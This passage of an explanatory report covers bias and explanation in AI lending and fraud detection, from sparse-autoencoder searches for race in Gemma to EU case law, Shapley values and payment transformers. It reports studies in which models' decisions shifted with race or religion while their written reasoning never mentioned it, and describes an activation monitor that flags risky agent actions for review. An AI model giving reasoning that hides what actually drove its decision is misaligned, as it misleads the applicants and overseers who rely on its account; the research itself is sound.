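Tripathy and Buckmann also searched for race with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They used Google's ready-made SAEs at four layers of Gemma, each with about 16,000 features. They ranked the features by how much their strength varied with the race associated with the name, after allowing for the financial details. None of the top features had a recognisable connection to race.

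They suggest that race is spread across many features, or that the SAEs were too small to have a separate feature for it. SAE size is probably not the full explanation, because the study of hospital notes found a race feature in an older Gemma model with SAEs of about the same size. Those notes contained far more clues to race than a name does.

The signal's small size could also explain the result. An SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, and its error is usually larger than 1 per cent. Training penalises every active feature, so an SAE may reach a lower loss by leaving out a difference as small as μ. If the researchers looked only at the last token, as they did for μ, they would also have missed a feature that was active on the name itself.

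Larger SAEs can pick out useful financial concepts. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, started with 131,072 features in Gemma-2-9B and kept 7,278 that responded to 46 topics, such as leverage and risk aversion. When they steered the model towards derivatives, it produced words such as "option" and "straddle", which suggests the labels were right. This success may not carry over to the mortgage case, because financial texts discuss derivatives openly and the mortgage applications never mentioned race. The method also can't reveal a topic that isn't on its prepared list.

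A bank therefore shouldn't treat the absence of a race feature as evidence that a model has no information about race. In this case, simply averaging the differences between pairs revealed information that the SAEs missed.

### What it means for an applicant

A bias that appears only under strong steering does no direct harm to the people in these 1,500 pairs. Nobody adds vectors to the activations in an ordinary mortgage decision, and changing the name made almost no difference to the outcome. It would be wrong to tell a refused applicant that hidden racism in Gemma caused the refusal.

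The information could start to affect decisions if something else changes. Tripathy and Buckmann also found that someone with control over the system could deliberately make it discriminate. A bank might cause milder discrimination by accident if it rewrote the prompt or trained the model further, so it would need to repeat its tests after either change.

There is evidence that a change of prompt can be enough. In the hiring study from the first section, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks first gave four open-weight models short prompts with instructions not to discriminate. The gaps in interview rates between Black and White candidates stayed below 2 percentage points. When they added details about the company, such as a description of its culture, all four models began to favour Black candidates. For Mistral Small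 24B, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points.

Gemma-3-12B was one of the four. It gave equal mortgage outcomes to both sets of names, but it produced a racial gap in the hiring study without any change to its activations. In the mortgage study, steering Gemma towards the Black-associated average led to denials, whereas in the hiring study Black-associated names made an interview more likely. The tasks differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but the effect of strong steering in one task was a poor guide to the direction of bias in the other.

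Karvonen and Marks also tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, leading commercial models at the time. When the prompt included the company details, these models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to write out their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10 per cent of candidates. The researchers examined 63 CVs for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and the model never mentioned either in its reasoning.

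### Moving every candidate to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps in the open-weight models by editing activations. They found a race direction in a similar way to Tripathy and Buckmann, by averaging activations for each group and taking the difference. But they removed the difference between candidates instead of adding to it:

new activation = old activation − (reading − midpoint) × direction

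The reading is the activation's position along the race direction. The midpoint is halfway between the two group averages. If candidates with White-associated names average 6 and those with Black-associated names average 4, the edit sets every candidate's reading to 5. The researchers did the same for gender and applied the edit at every layer and token.

Setting the reading to zero would also remove the difference, but it damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could no longer give valid answers. For a reading that normally lies between 4 and 6, zero may be far outside the usual range. This is another reason to be careful with the mortgage result, since a large change to activations damaged models from the same family.

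The midpoint edit kept the gaps small, even though the researchers had found the direction using a separate set of invented scenarios. It also helped when the prompts contained no racially associated names and the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college such as Howard or Morehouse. The edit had small side effects on most models, but Gemma-3-12B's score on a general knowledge test fell from 73.2 to 69.5 per cent.

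This is stronger evidence that race information can affect decisions than the steering experiment provided. The edit moved each candidate a short distance, to a point between two ordinary values, and reduced a gap that had arisen without steering.

It also held up better than instructions. Every prompt in the hiring study told the models not to discriminate, but the gaps still appeared. Instructions can also have side effects. Chen and colleagues found that telling a model to be more risk-averse changed many unrelated concepts, and a strong enough instruction made it choose the less valuable of two equally risky projects. Steering a single SAE feature for risk aversion did not cause that mistake.

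### What wider output tests can catch

Some failures that a simple audit misses are visible in a model's outputs if the auditor tests more than names. In Tripathy and Buckmann's applications, all three models treated the two sets of names equally, but a name is only one possible clue to race. Agarwal and colleagues never stated an applicant's race and instead varied the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. A bank that tested only names would miss any bias triggered by clues like this.

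The prompt should also resemble the one the bank will use, although adding detail doesn't always increase bias. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) asked models to suggest mortgage rates and generally found smaller racial gaps when the prompt gave a fuller financial profile, including income and debts. Those facts are relevant to the loan and may reduce the influence of race on the rate, whereas a company's description of its culture in a hiring prompt contains nothing about the candidate.

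Approval is also only one step in a mortgage application. *MortarBench* (2026) tests AI agents on earlier steps, such as checking bank statements. In the test, models had to identify which added deposits could be of foreign origin, when the deposits differed only in the sender's name. Models picked deposits with non-English names 74 per cent of the time. An applicant whose employer has a Vietnamese name might face extra questions about their salary, even if the final decision treats everyone equally.

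Output tests can't cover every combination of prompt, model and applicant. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could also require developers to inject the difference vectors for race, gender and age at sensitive layers and show that this doesn't systematically change outcomes. Almost any model would fail this test without a limit on the vectors' length, because a long enough vector can disrupt any computation. The regulator would need to base the limit on the differences that real names produce, and compare the results with those from random vectors of the same length.

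A test like this could help an auditor choose which prompts and groups to examine more closely. It wouldn't supply the reasons a lender must give a refused applicant, because μ is an average over 1,500 pairs and doesn't explain any one decision.

### Monitoring from inside at Barclays

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025), two researchers at the British bank Barclays, tried to use SAEs to flag biased language in loan files while a model is working. They wrote a few biased statements about gender, marital status and ethnicity, found the SAE features that responded to them, and measured what share of all active features these made up. A sentence calling a single mother with irregular income a high risk scored 0.41, and the system flagged it.

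A neutral sentence about assessing income and debts still scored 0.25, so many of these features probably respond to loan language in general. The published results cover only five invented sentences. The method looks for biased wording, which Tripathy and Buckmann's applications did not contain. It could help a bank catch a loan officer's prejudiced note, but it doesn't test whether a model treats two identical applications differently.

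In a second paper, *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) built a monitor for AI agents. Before each step, it averages the model's activations over the last 32 tokens and converts them into SAE features. One probe uses the features to predict whether the step needs a tool, such as a database search or a program that sends messages. Another predicts whether the action's risk is low, medium or high. A bank could let low-risk actions go ahead and hold the others for a person to review.

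They tested the monitor on gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-3-27B. A probe that read the activations directly predicted better, but they kept the SAE because it lets a reviewer see which labelled features led to a warning. When they removed the most important features, they measured the change in the monitor's prediction, not in the agent's actions. They acknowledge that this shows what the monitor relies on but doesn't establish that the features cause the agent's actions.

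*Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes the bank's system as a research setup. The system predicts tool use and risk, not unfair lending. Adapting it to detect racial bias would be difficult because Gemma's activations carried information about race even when its decisions were fair, so an alarm that responded to that information could go off for every applicant. A useful monitor would have to detect when race was influencing the decision, and no study here has shown how to do that for a single application.

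Anthropic's interpretability team is also putting more effort into monitoring. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team used to focus on breaking models down into understandable components but now gives more weight to work with nearer-term uses, including monitors that read a model's activations.

*Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring* points out that the provider of a closed model keeps control over it. A bank that buys access to one can still run paired tests with names, neighbourhoods and its own prompts, but it must rely on the provider to check the model's internals.

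## The right of a refused borrower to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because her rating was too low in an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer, called CK in the court papers, wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at the rating.

It took CK years to find out how the company had assessed her, as the Court of Justice of the European Union recounts in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judgment that eventually settled the law. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected everything it hadn't already told her. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative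 Court ruled against the company, because CK couldn't work out from this how it had produced her score. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused because it considered that the company had told her enough, although the company had added nothing since the ruling.

CK sued again, and Vienna's Administrative Court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to disclose the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

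CK had good reason to want to check the assessment, because the information the company had given her, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good. Yet according to the assessment the operator used, she could not pay €10 a month. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much a company has to explain in such a case, and the Court ruled on 27 February 2025. The assessment came from a scoring formula, but the ruling covers automated decisions in general, so it also applies to a bank that uses an LLM.

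### What the Court requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Legal scholars argued for years over whether those words created a right to an explanation, a debate that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that they do. A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data in reaching the result. The person must be able to understand which data the company used and how, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the ruling.

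The Court derived this from another right in the GDPR, which lets people contest a fully automated decision that seriously affects them, give their own view of it, and have a human look at it. They can't use that right properly without knowing the reasons for the decision.

This is also why handing over the algorithm isn't enough. A customer given the complete rule, a formula with 200 terms, may still not know why the company turned her down. The Court rejected a detailed description of every step for the same reason. An explanation has to be concise and in plain language, and the company has to give one even if its method is complicated. A bank therefore can't use an LLM's billions of parameters as a reason not to explain the model's decision.

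The Court suggested that one acceptable explanation would be to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation.

For LLMs, the words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful explanation, not just a plausible one. It is less clear how a customer could tell the difference. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must be able to verify the company's account. The Court of Justice pointed to her separate right to see her data and her credit profile, and said that the company must explain why the profile differed from the favourable result it had sent her. The Court did not require the company to supply everything on the expert's list.

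A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk. The Court ruled this out because the interests must be weighed case by case, and the result can't be a refusal to provide any information at all.

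### Other laws on refusing credit

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only if a decision is "solely" automated, so a bank might try to avoid them by having an employee sign each refusal. The EU Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) explains that an agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The score still counts as one if a loan officer reviews it but follows nearly every score. A bank whose officers read an LLM's summary and often disagree with it could still fall outside the rules.

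The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has a lower threshold, since the credit assessment only has to involve automated processing of personal data. Under Article 18(8), borrowers can ask for human intervention, a clear explanation, a chance to give their view, and a review of the decision. These rights apply from 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects. Górski finds this vague, because "logic" could mean anything from a note that the lender used AI to a full set of formulas. The directive doesn't cover mortgages, which have their own directive.

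Article 86 of the AI Act gives a similar right to people harmed by a decision that relies on a "high-risk" AI system. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The high-risk list includes systems that assess creditworthiness, but not those that detect fraud.

The start date of Article 86 is open to argument. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the original date, 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports. The postponed rules are in Chapter III of the Act, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the general date of August 2026 still stands. Article 86 therefore appears to apply already, though a lender could argue that Chapter III also contains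 the rules that define a high-risk system, so no system counts as one until those rules apply.

For consumer loans, the date may not matter. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, and Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific reasons, either with the refusal or on request. The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties if the lender used a credit report. In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in guidance that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. That duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so it would remain if the guidance were withdrawn.

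### Dividing a score among three factors

To give reasons for a score, a lender has to work out how much each factor contributed. Suppose a lender uses this invented formula:

score = 520 + 3 × income − debts − penalty

Income is in thousands of euros a year, and debts are yearly repayments as a percentage of income. A missed payment lowers the score by 20 points, or by 60 if debts are above 40 per cent of income. The lender approves anyone with a score of at least 560.

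An applicant earns €30,000, repays €15,000 a year (50 per cent of her income) and has missed one payment. Her score is 520 + 90 − 50 − 60 = 500, so the lender refuses her. A typical applicant earns €40,000, spends 20 per cent of it on debt repayments, has missed no payments and scores 620.

The explanation has to divide the 120-point difference between these scores among three factors. The missed payment's share is hard to determine because missing a payment lowers the score by 20 points for someone with light debts but by 60 for this applicant. The extra 40 points could be attributed to the missed payment or to the debts.

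The Shapley value settles this with a method from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. The lender starts with the typical applicant, replaces her details one at a time with the refused applicant's, and notes how much the score changes at each step. It does this in every possible order and averages the results:

Shapley value of a factor = average over all orders of (score after adding the factor − score before adding it)

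| Order | Income | Debts | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debts, missed payment | −30 | −30 | −60 |
| Income, missed payment, debts | −30 | −70 | −20 |
| Debts, income, missed payment | −30 | −30 | −60 |
| Debts, missed payment, income | −30 | −30 | −60 |
| Missed payment, income, debts | −30 | −70 | −20 |
| Missed payment, debts, income | −30 | −70 | −20 |
| **Shapley value** | **−30** | **−50** | **−40** |

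The three values add up to −120, the gap between 620 and 500. Debts and the missed payment share the extra 40 points equally. A lender that had to list reasons in order of importance would put her debts first, then the missed payment, then her income.

These numbers depend on who the lender compares the applicant with. If the typical applicant also earned €30,000, income would have a Shapley value of zero, even though the refused applicant's score would be the same. A lender that reports such values in a letter should therefore tell the applicant who it compared her with.

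Three factors can be ordered in six ways, but 20 factors can be ordered in more than two quintillion. Lenders use SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a family of methods that estimates Shapley values, often by sampling a few of these orders. Even this is slow for an LLM, because every step requires running the model again. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) used only four orders per case and still needed about 440 runs to explain one loan application with 21 factors.

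### With this much more income, approved

A counterfactual explanation for the same applicant would be "With €20,000 more income, you would have been approved." An income of €50,000 gives 520 + 150 − 50 − 60 = 560, just enough. But she would also have reached 560 if she hadn't missed the payment, or if her debts had been 30 per cent of her income. All three statements are true, and the lender can choose which to send.

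The income figure could also mislead her. It is based on her debts staying at 50 per cent of her income, so her repayments would have to rise from €15,000 to €25,000 along with her salary. If they stay at €15,000, she needs only €7,500 more income. At €37,500, her debts fall to 40 per cent of her income, the larger penalty no longer applies, and her score is 572.5. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, note that counterfactuals often ignore such connections between factors, so following them can be needlessly hard or impossible.

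A bank can check a counterfactual explanation of an LLM's decision with a single paired test. Finding a useful counterfactual takes more work, especially if the applicant wrote a letter, because a letter has no fields to adjust and someone has to decide which changes to try.

### Asking an LLM how it used the factors

Asking the model for an explanation would be much cheaper. AlMarri and colleagues tested whether its explanation would be right, using four small open-weight LLMs and three tasks. The models had to estimate the probability that a Polish company would go bankrupt within a year, that a borrower would repay a loan, or that a finance worker in Hong Kong would not renew their licence. Each prompt listed the factors and their values.

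The researchers used SHAP on 250 cases per task to measure how each numerical factor affected a model's probabilities. They recorded a factor's effect as positive if the correlation between its values and its SHAP values was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1, and neutral otherwise. They then asked the model whether each factor's impact would be positive, neutral or negative. Random guessing would match SHAP a third of the time.

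The table gives the results when the prompt also asked for a brief reason. Asking for a reason raised average agreement by 2 to 8 percentage points.

| Model | Loan factors that matched SHAP | Average match over three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 8 of 12 | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7 of 12 | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 of 12 | 37% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3 of 12 | 29% |

With only 12 loan factors, luck plays a large part, and a model that guessed at random would get at least seven right about once in 15 tries. But the models also made mistakes about the three factors that most influenced their own answers. For the most important bankruptcy factor, Qwen-2.5-7B answered "positive" although SHAP showed a strongly negative effect. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models responded to the factors' names, since words such as "cash" and "profit" sound favourable, and suggest replacing the names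 with neutral labels.

The models were asked a slightly different question from the one a refused borrower would ask. The prompt mentioned the impact of a factor on "the classification task", which could reasonably be read as a question about loans in general rather than about the model's own behaviour. The results show that what these models wrote about loans was a poor guide to how they judged them, but they don't show what the models would write about a particular refusal after making it.

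The SHAP values are estimates too, and with four orders per case they may be noisy. A factor that helps up to a point and then hurts could also count as neutral. The models weren't good at the task either. On the loan data, the best of them had an AUROC of 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing. Larger models may be better at judging loans and at describing their judgement, but this experiment can't show whether they are.

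AlMarri and colleagues also compared the LLMs with LightGBM, a widely used conventional method that combines many decision trees. On average, the LLMs and LightGBM agreed on the direction of a factor's effect only 55 to 60 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. A bank that replaces its scoring model with an LLM therefore can't keep giving refused borrowers the old model's reasons.

### Asking an LLM to explain another model

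Many lenders will keep their conventional scoring models and use an LLM only to write the letters. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, using 39,239 loans from LendingClub, a US online lender. They trained two scoring models on 24 factors: a logistic regression, which gives each factor a fixed weight, and XGBoost, which combines decision trees. They then gave GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 test cases, half of which the scoring model had predicted wrongly.

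In the easier test, the LLMs received a ranking of the factors and had to return it unchanged, which they did in all but one of 3,000 attempts. In that one, the LLM changed a record of late payments over two years to one over two months, a small error that would matter to the borrower.

In the harder test, the LLMs received the applicant's details, the loan's outcome and the predicted probability of default, but no ranking. They had to name the four most important factors, about as many reasons as a US refusal notice usually gives. In one version, the prompt also included two other applicants with the correct rankings. The table shows how many of the four factors, on average, were in the scoring model's top four.

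| Scoring model and prompt | GPT-4-turbo | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no examples | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Logistic regression, two examples | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| XGBoost, no examples | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| XGBoost, two examples | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Picking four of the 24 factors at random would give 0.7, so without examples the LLMs did little better than chance and sometimes worse. Even in the best result, nearly half of the reasons were wrong.

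Scores below chance suggest that the LLMs consistently chose the wrong factors, perhaps the ones a credit textbook would stress. The low scores may also be partly due to how the researchers ranked factors for the logistic regression. They multiplied each weight by the applicant's value, which measures the factor's contribution relative to zero rather than to a typical applicant. In the invented formula above, an income of €30,000 would contribute +90 and rank as the most important factor, even though it is below average and counted against the applicant. Whether this affected the experiment depends on how the researchers scaled the factors. The LLMs also did poorly on the XGBoost rankings, which came from SHAP and don't have this problem.

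Newer LLMs may not do much better at this task. The LLMs in the experiment had no access to the scoring model, so they could only guess how it worked, and a more capable LLM would also have to guess. Geng and colleagues conclude that lenders should calculate the ranking with an established method and let the LLM put it into words. The near-perfect result in the easier test supports this, but in that test the LLMs only had to return a list. An LLM writing a full letter has more chances to make a mistake, such as describing a factor that helped the applicant as one that hurt.

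### Correct explanations of wrong decisions

Górski thinks that even if a lender follows this advice and sends accurate Shapley values in a clear letter, the applicant may gain nothing, and calls such compliance a "regulatory fiction". In research that Górski cites, even lawyers didn't know what to do with the output of SHAP and similar methods. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* traces a related objection to Edwards and Veale, who argued in 2017 that an accurate explanation isn't meaningful if the person can't use it to challenge the decision.

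Górski proposes that lenders justify a refusal instead of describing the model's internal workings. The justification would give the facts of the case, the relevant laws and contract terms, and an argument that connects them to the refusal. People similarly expect a judge to give reasons they can examine and challenge on appeal, not to describe which neurons fired during the trial.

Such a justification would help an applicant check whether the refusal followed the lender's own rules. But a lender can write a convincing justification for a decision that had other causes, just as Claude Sonnet 4 gave financial reasons for loan decisions that religion had influenced. A justification that leaves out how the model reached its result also fits poorly with the Court's demand for the principles "actually applied".

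Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) make a more technical criticism in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They ask what would show that a refusal was wrong, and distinguish two kinds of error. One is refusing an applicant who would have repaid the loan, which nobody can know at the time. The other is misjudging the applicant's risk, given the details the model had. They prove that common explanation methods, even together with sound intuitions about lending, can show only that an error exists somewhere close to the applicant's case.

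Under the invented formula, an applicant with an income of €37,500 and one missed payment scores 572.5 if debts are 40 per cent of income, and 531.5 if they are 41 per cent. The lender approves the first applicant and refuses the second. Someone refused at 41 per cent could fairly object that such similar applicants should get the same decision. If they should, the lender has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may have been the approval.

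The same applies to LIME, a method that fits a straight-line formula to the model's behaviour on applications similar to one applicant's. If LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, the model has probably got something wrong, but it could still be right to refuse the loan she asked for.

Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that would justify reversing a decision. The simplest is a data error that changes the result when corrected, such as a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. Another is a relevant fact missing from the model's inputs, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.

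The third is disagreement between models that are equally good. Suppose the lender trains 100 models in the same way, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 approve her. Whichever decision her details justify, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a lender that picked one at random had at least a 30 per cent chance of picking one that gets her case wrong. That is a good argument for a second look. Producing this evidence with an LLM is expensive, although a bank that trains an existing LLM further on its own records could repeat that further training several times.

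Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to much of this. The right to give one's view could include submitting new facts, and the right to an explanation could include learning how uncertain the decision was. No court has interpreted the rights that broadly. In CK's case, the best evidence of a mistake was the contradiction between the good score the company had sent her and the assessment the operator received. She needed both documents to see it, and the judgment does give her a right to the assessment.

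### Enough to demand a review

Huang and Grote defend a more modest use of counterfactuals. An applicant needs strong evidence to have a decision overturned, but only has to show a serious possibility of error to have the lender review it, and a counterfactual can show that. If an applicant would have been approved with a different ethnic background, they have grounds to demand a review, even if the lender treats ethnic groups equally on average.

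A counterfactual explanation that helps a refused applicant plan rarely helps her challenge the decision. If the lender tells her that €20,000 more income would have been enough, she has a target, but the explanation presupposes that the refusal was correct. To challenge it, she needs to know whether it depended on things she can't change or the lender shouldn't use, such as her age, sex or ethnic background. Counterfactuals about income and about these characteristics may all be true of the same refusal, and a lender that chooses which to disclose is likely to choose income. Huang and Grote borrow the term "explanation hacking" for this kind of selection.

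Requiring lenders to test every forbidden factor would be complicated, because factors can matter in combination. A lender's model might still refuse an applicant if only her race or only her sex were changed, but approve her if both were. With three yes-or-no characteristics, there are seven possible combinations of changes to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting applicants ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend something similar, so the two papers are closer than their disagreement over counterfactuals suggests. With an LLM, each question would be a paired test that the applicant designs. For nearly all of Gemma's mortgage decisions in the previous section, a question about race would have correctly shown no effect.

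What-if questions, or counterfactuals, are an indirect way to find some mistakes. In an example from Huang and Grote, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its record of her debts is out of date. A counterfactual would reveal the error to her only if it happened to mention a debt limit that she already met. The bank could more easily show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

With unlimited questions, someone could also get enough answers to copy the model or infer other people's data, and well-off applicants would be better placed to learn how to present themselves. Many people wouldn't know what to ask. Huang and Grote would like case workers with some knowledge of both the law and the model to help them. They don't say how much of this cost is reasonable, but it would be easier to justify for a mortgage than for a phone contract at €10 a month.

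## Card fraud alerts and the analysts who review them

A card payment needs an answer in a fraction of a second, while a mortgage decision can take days. Fraud teams now use transformers trained on payments instead of text to score transactions, and LLMs to write up the suspicious ones for staff. Both kinds of model are transformers, which are networks of attention and MLP layers like those in the first section.

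### One payment, from record to decision

Suppose a customer buys running shoes online for $180, and the shop takes payments through Antom, a brand of the payments company Ant International. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Antom checks such a payment. One program works out facts about the payment and fetches earlier payments by the same user, card and device. Fetching the history takes 50 to 60 milliseconds. A model then uses the facts and the history to produce a risk score in about 47 milliseconds, and another program combines the score with the company's rules to reach a decision. The whole process has to finish within 250 milliseconds.

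The model works on numbers, so the record has to be converted. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) explains how Visa's model does this. The amount is put on a logarithmic scale because a few payments are far larger than the rest. The code for the United States, 840, is converted to a row number in a table, such as 58, and the model looks up the list of numbers in that row, much as an LLM does for a token. The model then merges the lists for each payment into one and puts the card's payments in date order. Attention lets it add information from several hundred earlier payments to the list for the shoe purchase.

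What the score leads to depends on thresholds. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, give those of a large online retailer whose model scored payments from 0 to 1,000:

| Score | Share of payments | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Below 500 | 82.1% | Approve automatically |
| 500 to 617 | 14.7% | Send to an analyst |
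| Above 617 | 3.2% | Refuse automatically |

The retailer's own rules sent some further payments to analysts whatever their score.

Many firms still use decision trees for the fraud score. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a European bank whose tree-based model uses 87 factors, such as the amount spent on the card in the past hour. The bank produces the score and an explanation of it within 200 milliseconds.

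### Visa's two payment models

Yeh and colleagues trained TREASURE on about six billion payments by 30 million cardholders. It learned to predict a card's next payment, as an LLM predicts the next token, and to flag abnormal ones. In tests on past data, it was 111 per cent better at detecting abnormal behaviour than the system Visa was using. Visa keeps the measure secret, so outsiders cannot calculate how much more fraud the model would catch. A version trained only to flag abnormal payments was 96 per cent better than Visa's system, which suggests that learning to predict purchases added fairly little. Visa had not yet fully deployed the model.

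Dou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe another Visa model in *TransactionGPT* and explain why they didn't use an LLM. Payment records are mostly numbers and codes, so an LLM's knowledge of language takes a lot of computation and helps little. The researchers tested both approaches on predicting what type of merchant a customer would pay next. A version of TransactionGPT with 56 million parameters did better than Llama 2 with 7 billion, and took 0.27 milliseconds instead of 84.9. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and a newer LLM might predict better, but it would be unlikely to match that speed.

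The researchers used an LLM to turn descriptions of merchant categories into starting values for TransactionGPT. This raised TransactionGPT's improvement over Visa's production model in detecting anomalies from about 19 to 22 per cent.

The model also depended on roughly 400 factors designed for the task. Simpler versions without them did about 90 per cent worse than the production model. These factors are useful for explanations too because, unlike a position in an activation, each has a definition an analyst can look up.

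### Antom's four-month experiment

The Antom model has about 7 billion parameters and uses about 1.7 billion of them for any one task. It combines payment histories, facts about the current payment and a graph of connections between users.

From 8 June to 14 October 2026, Ant randomly divided payments among this model and two systems it already used, an older one built from decision trees and a newer neural network. Until 2 August, all three only scored payments. After that, each intervened in the 0.5 per cent of payments it rated riskiest.

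| | Older system | Newer system | Antom model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky payments found in the top 0.5% of scores | 7.39% | 16.52% | 29.79% |
| Loss rate compared with the older system | – | −18.18% | −37.88% |

A chargeback returns a disputed payment to the cardholder. The loss rate is the money lost to chargebacks, after successful disputes, as a share of the value of completed payments.

The company's headline figure, a reduction of 37.88 per cent, compares the model with the older system; against the newer one, the reduction was 24.07 per cent. The headline figure also appears to cover all four months, including the weeks when no model intervened. From August, when the decisions took effect, the chargeback rate was 28 per cent lower than with the older system, which is a safer estimate of the model's effect.

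Most of the people the model stops may still be honest. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, 100,000 payments include 100 frauds. If the model intervenes 500 times and finds 30 of those frauds, the other 470 interventions affect legitimate customers. The older system would find seven frauds and stop 493 legitimate payments, so the new model is better for customers as well as for Ant, though 470 people would still have reason to ask why they were stopped.

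### Maps of merchants and fraudsters

None of the three papers explains why a particular payment got its score. Yeh and colleagues map merchants by reducing each one's list of numbers to two dimensions. Merchants from the same country cluster together, and drug stores lie close to grocery stores. The maps show that the model has learned sensible things about merchants, but they don't explain why a customer's card was refused. Visa also withholds the names of TREASURE's input fields, so an outsider couldn't state a reason in words even with access to the model.

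TransactionGPT's map groups restaurants by city and airport, although the model received no location data in that test. The model's best guess for a customer's next restaurant was in the right state 84 per cent of the time and in the right city 42 per cent. The hospital studies similarly found that a model could infer race from other details in the notes. A payment company therefore can't assume that deleting a sensitive field stops its model from responding to that information.

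Han and colleagues mapped 2,880 payment histories that people had labelled. In one region of the map, most histories showed attempts to get around fraud controls, typically by retrying quickly at the same merchant. The median gap between attempts there was 4.8 minutes, compared with 22.8 hours elsewhere. An analyst could use the map to see which known pattern a new case resembles. The map wouldn't show whether the resemblance caused the model's score, because nobody removed the pattern from the model's activations and checked whether the score changed.

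A companion paper comes closer to explaining individual cases. He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a model of how fraudsters behave. It gives each step in a series of payments a score:

step score = sum of (weight × behaviour)

One behaviour is switching to another card on the same device straight after a refusal. If that had a weight of 0.8 and raising the amount had a weight of 0.3, a step with both would score 1.1, and an analyst could see how much each behaviour contributed. These scores measure how typical a step is of fraudsters, but the detector that blocks payments is a separate model and may block a payment for different reasons.

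### Three analysts, with and without explanations

Two experiments have tested whether explanations help analysts review alerts. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues asked three professional fraud analysts to approve or decline real payments to an online retailer. All 1,300 payments had scores in the uncertain range of the retailer's model.

The analysts first saw only the payment's details, then the details with the model's score, and finally an explanation as well. The explanation listed the six factors that had influenced the score most, with those that raised it in red and those that lowered it in green. The researchers compared SHAP and LIME, both described in the previous section, with TreeInterpreter, a method for decision trees.

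| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s |

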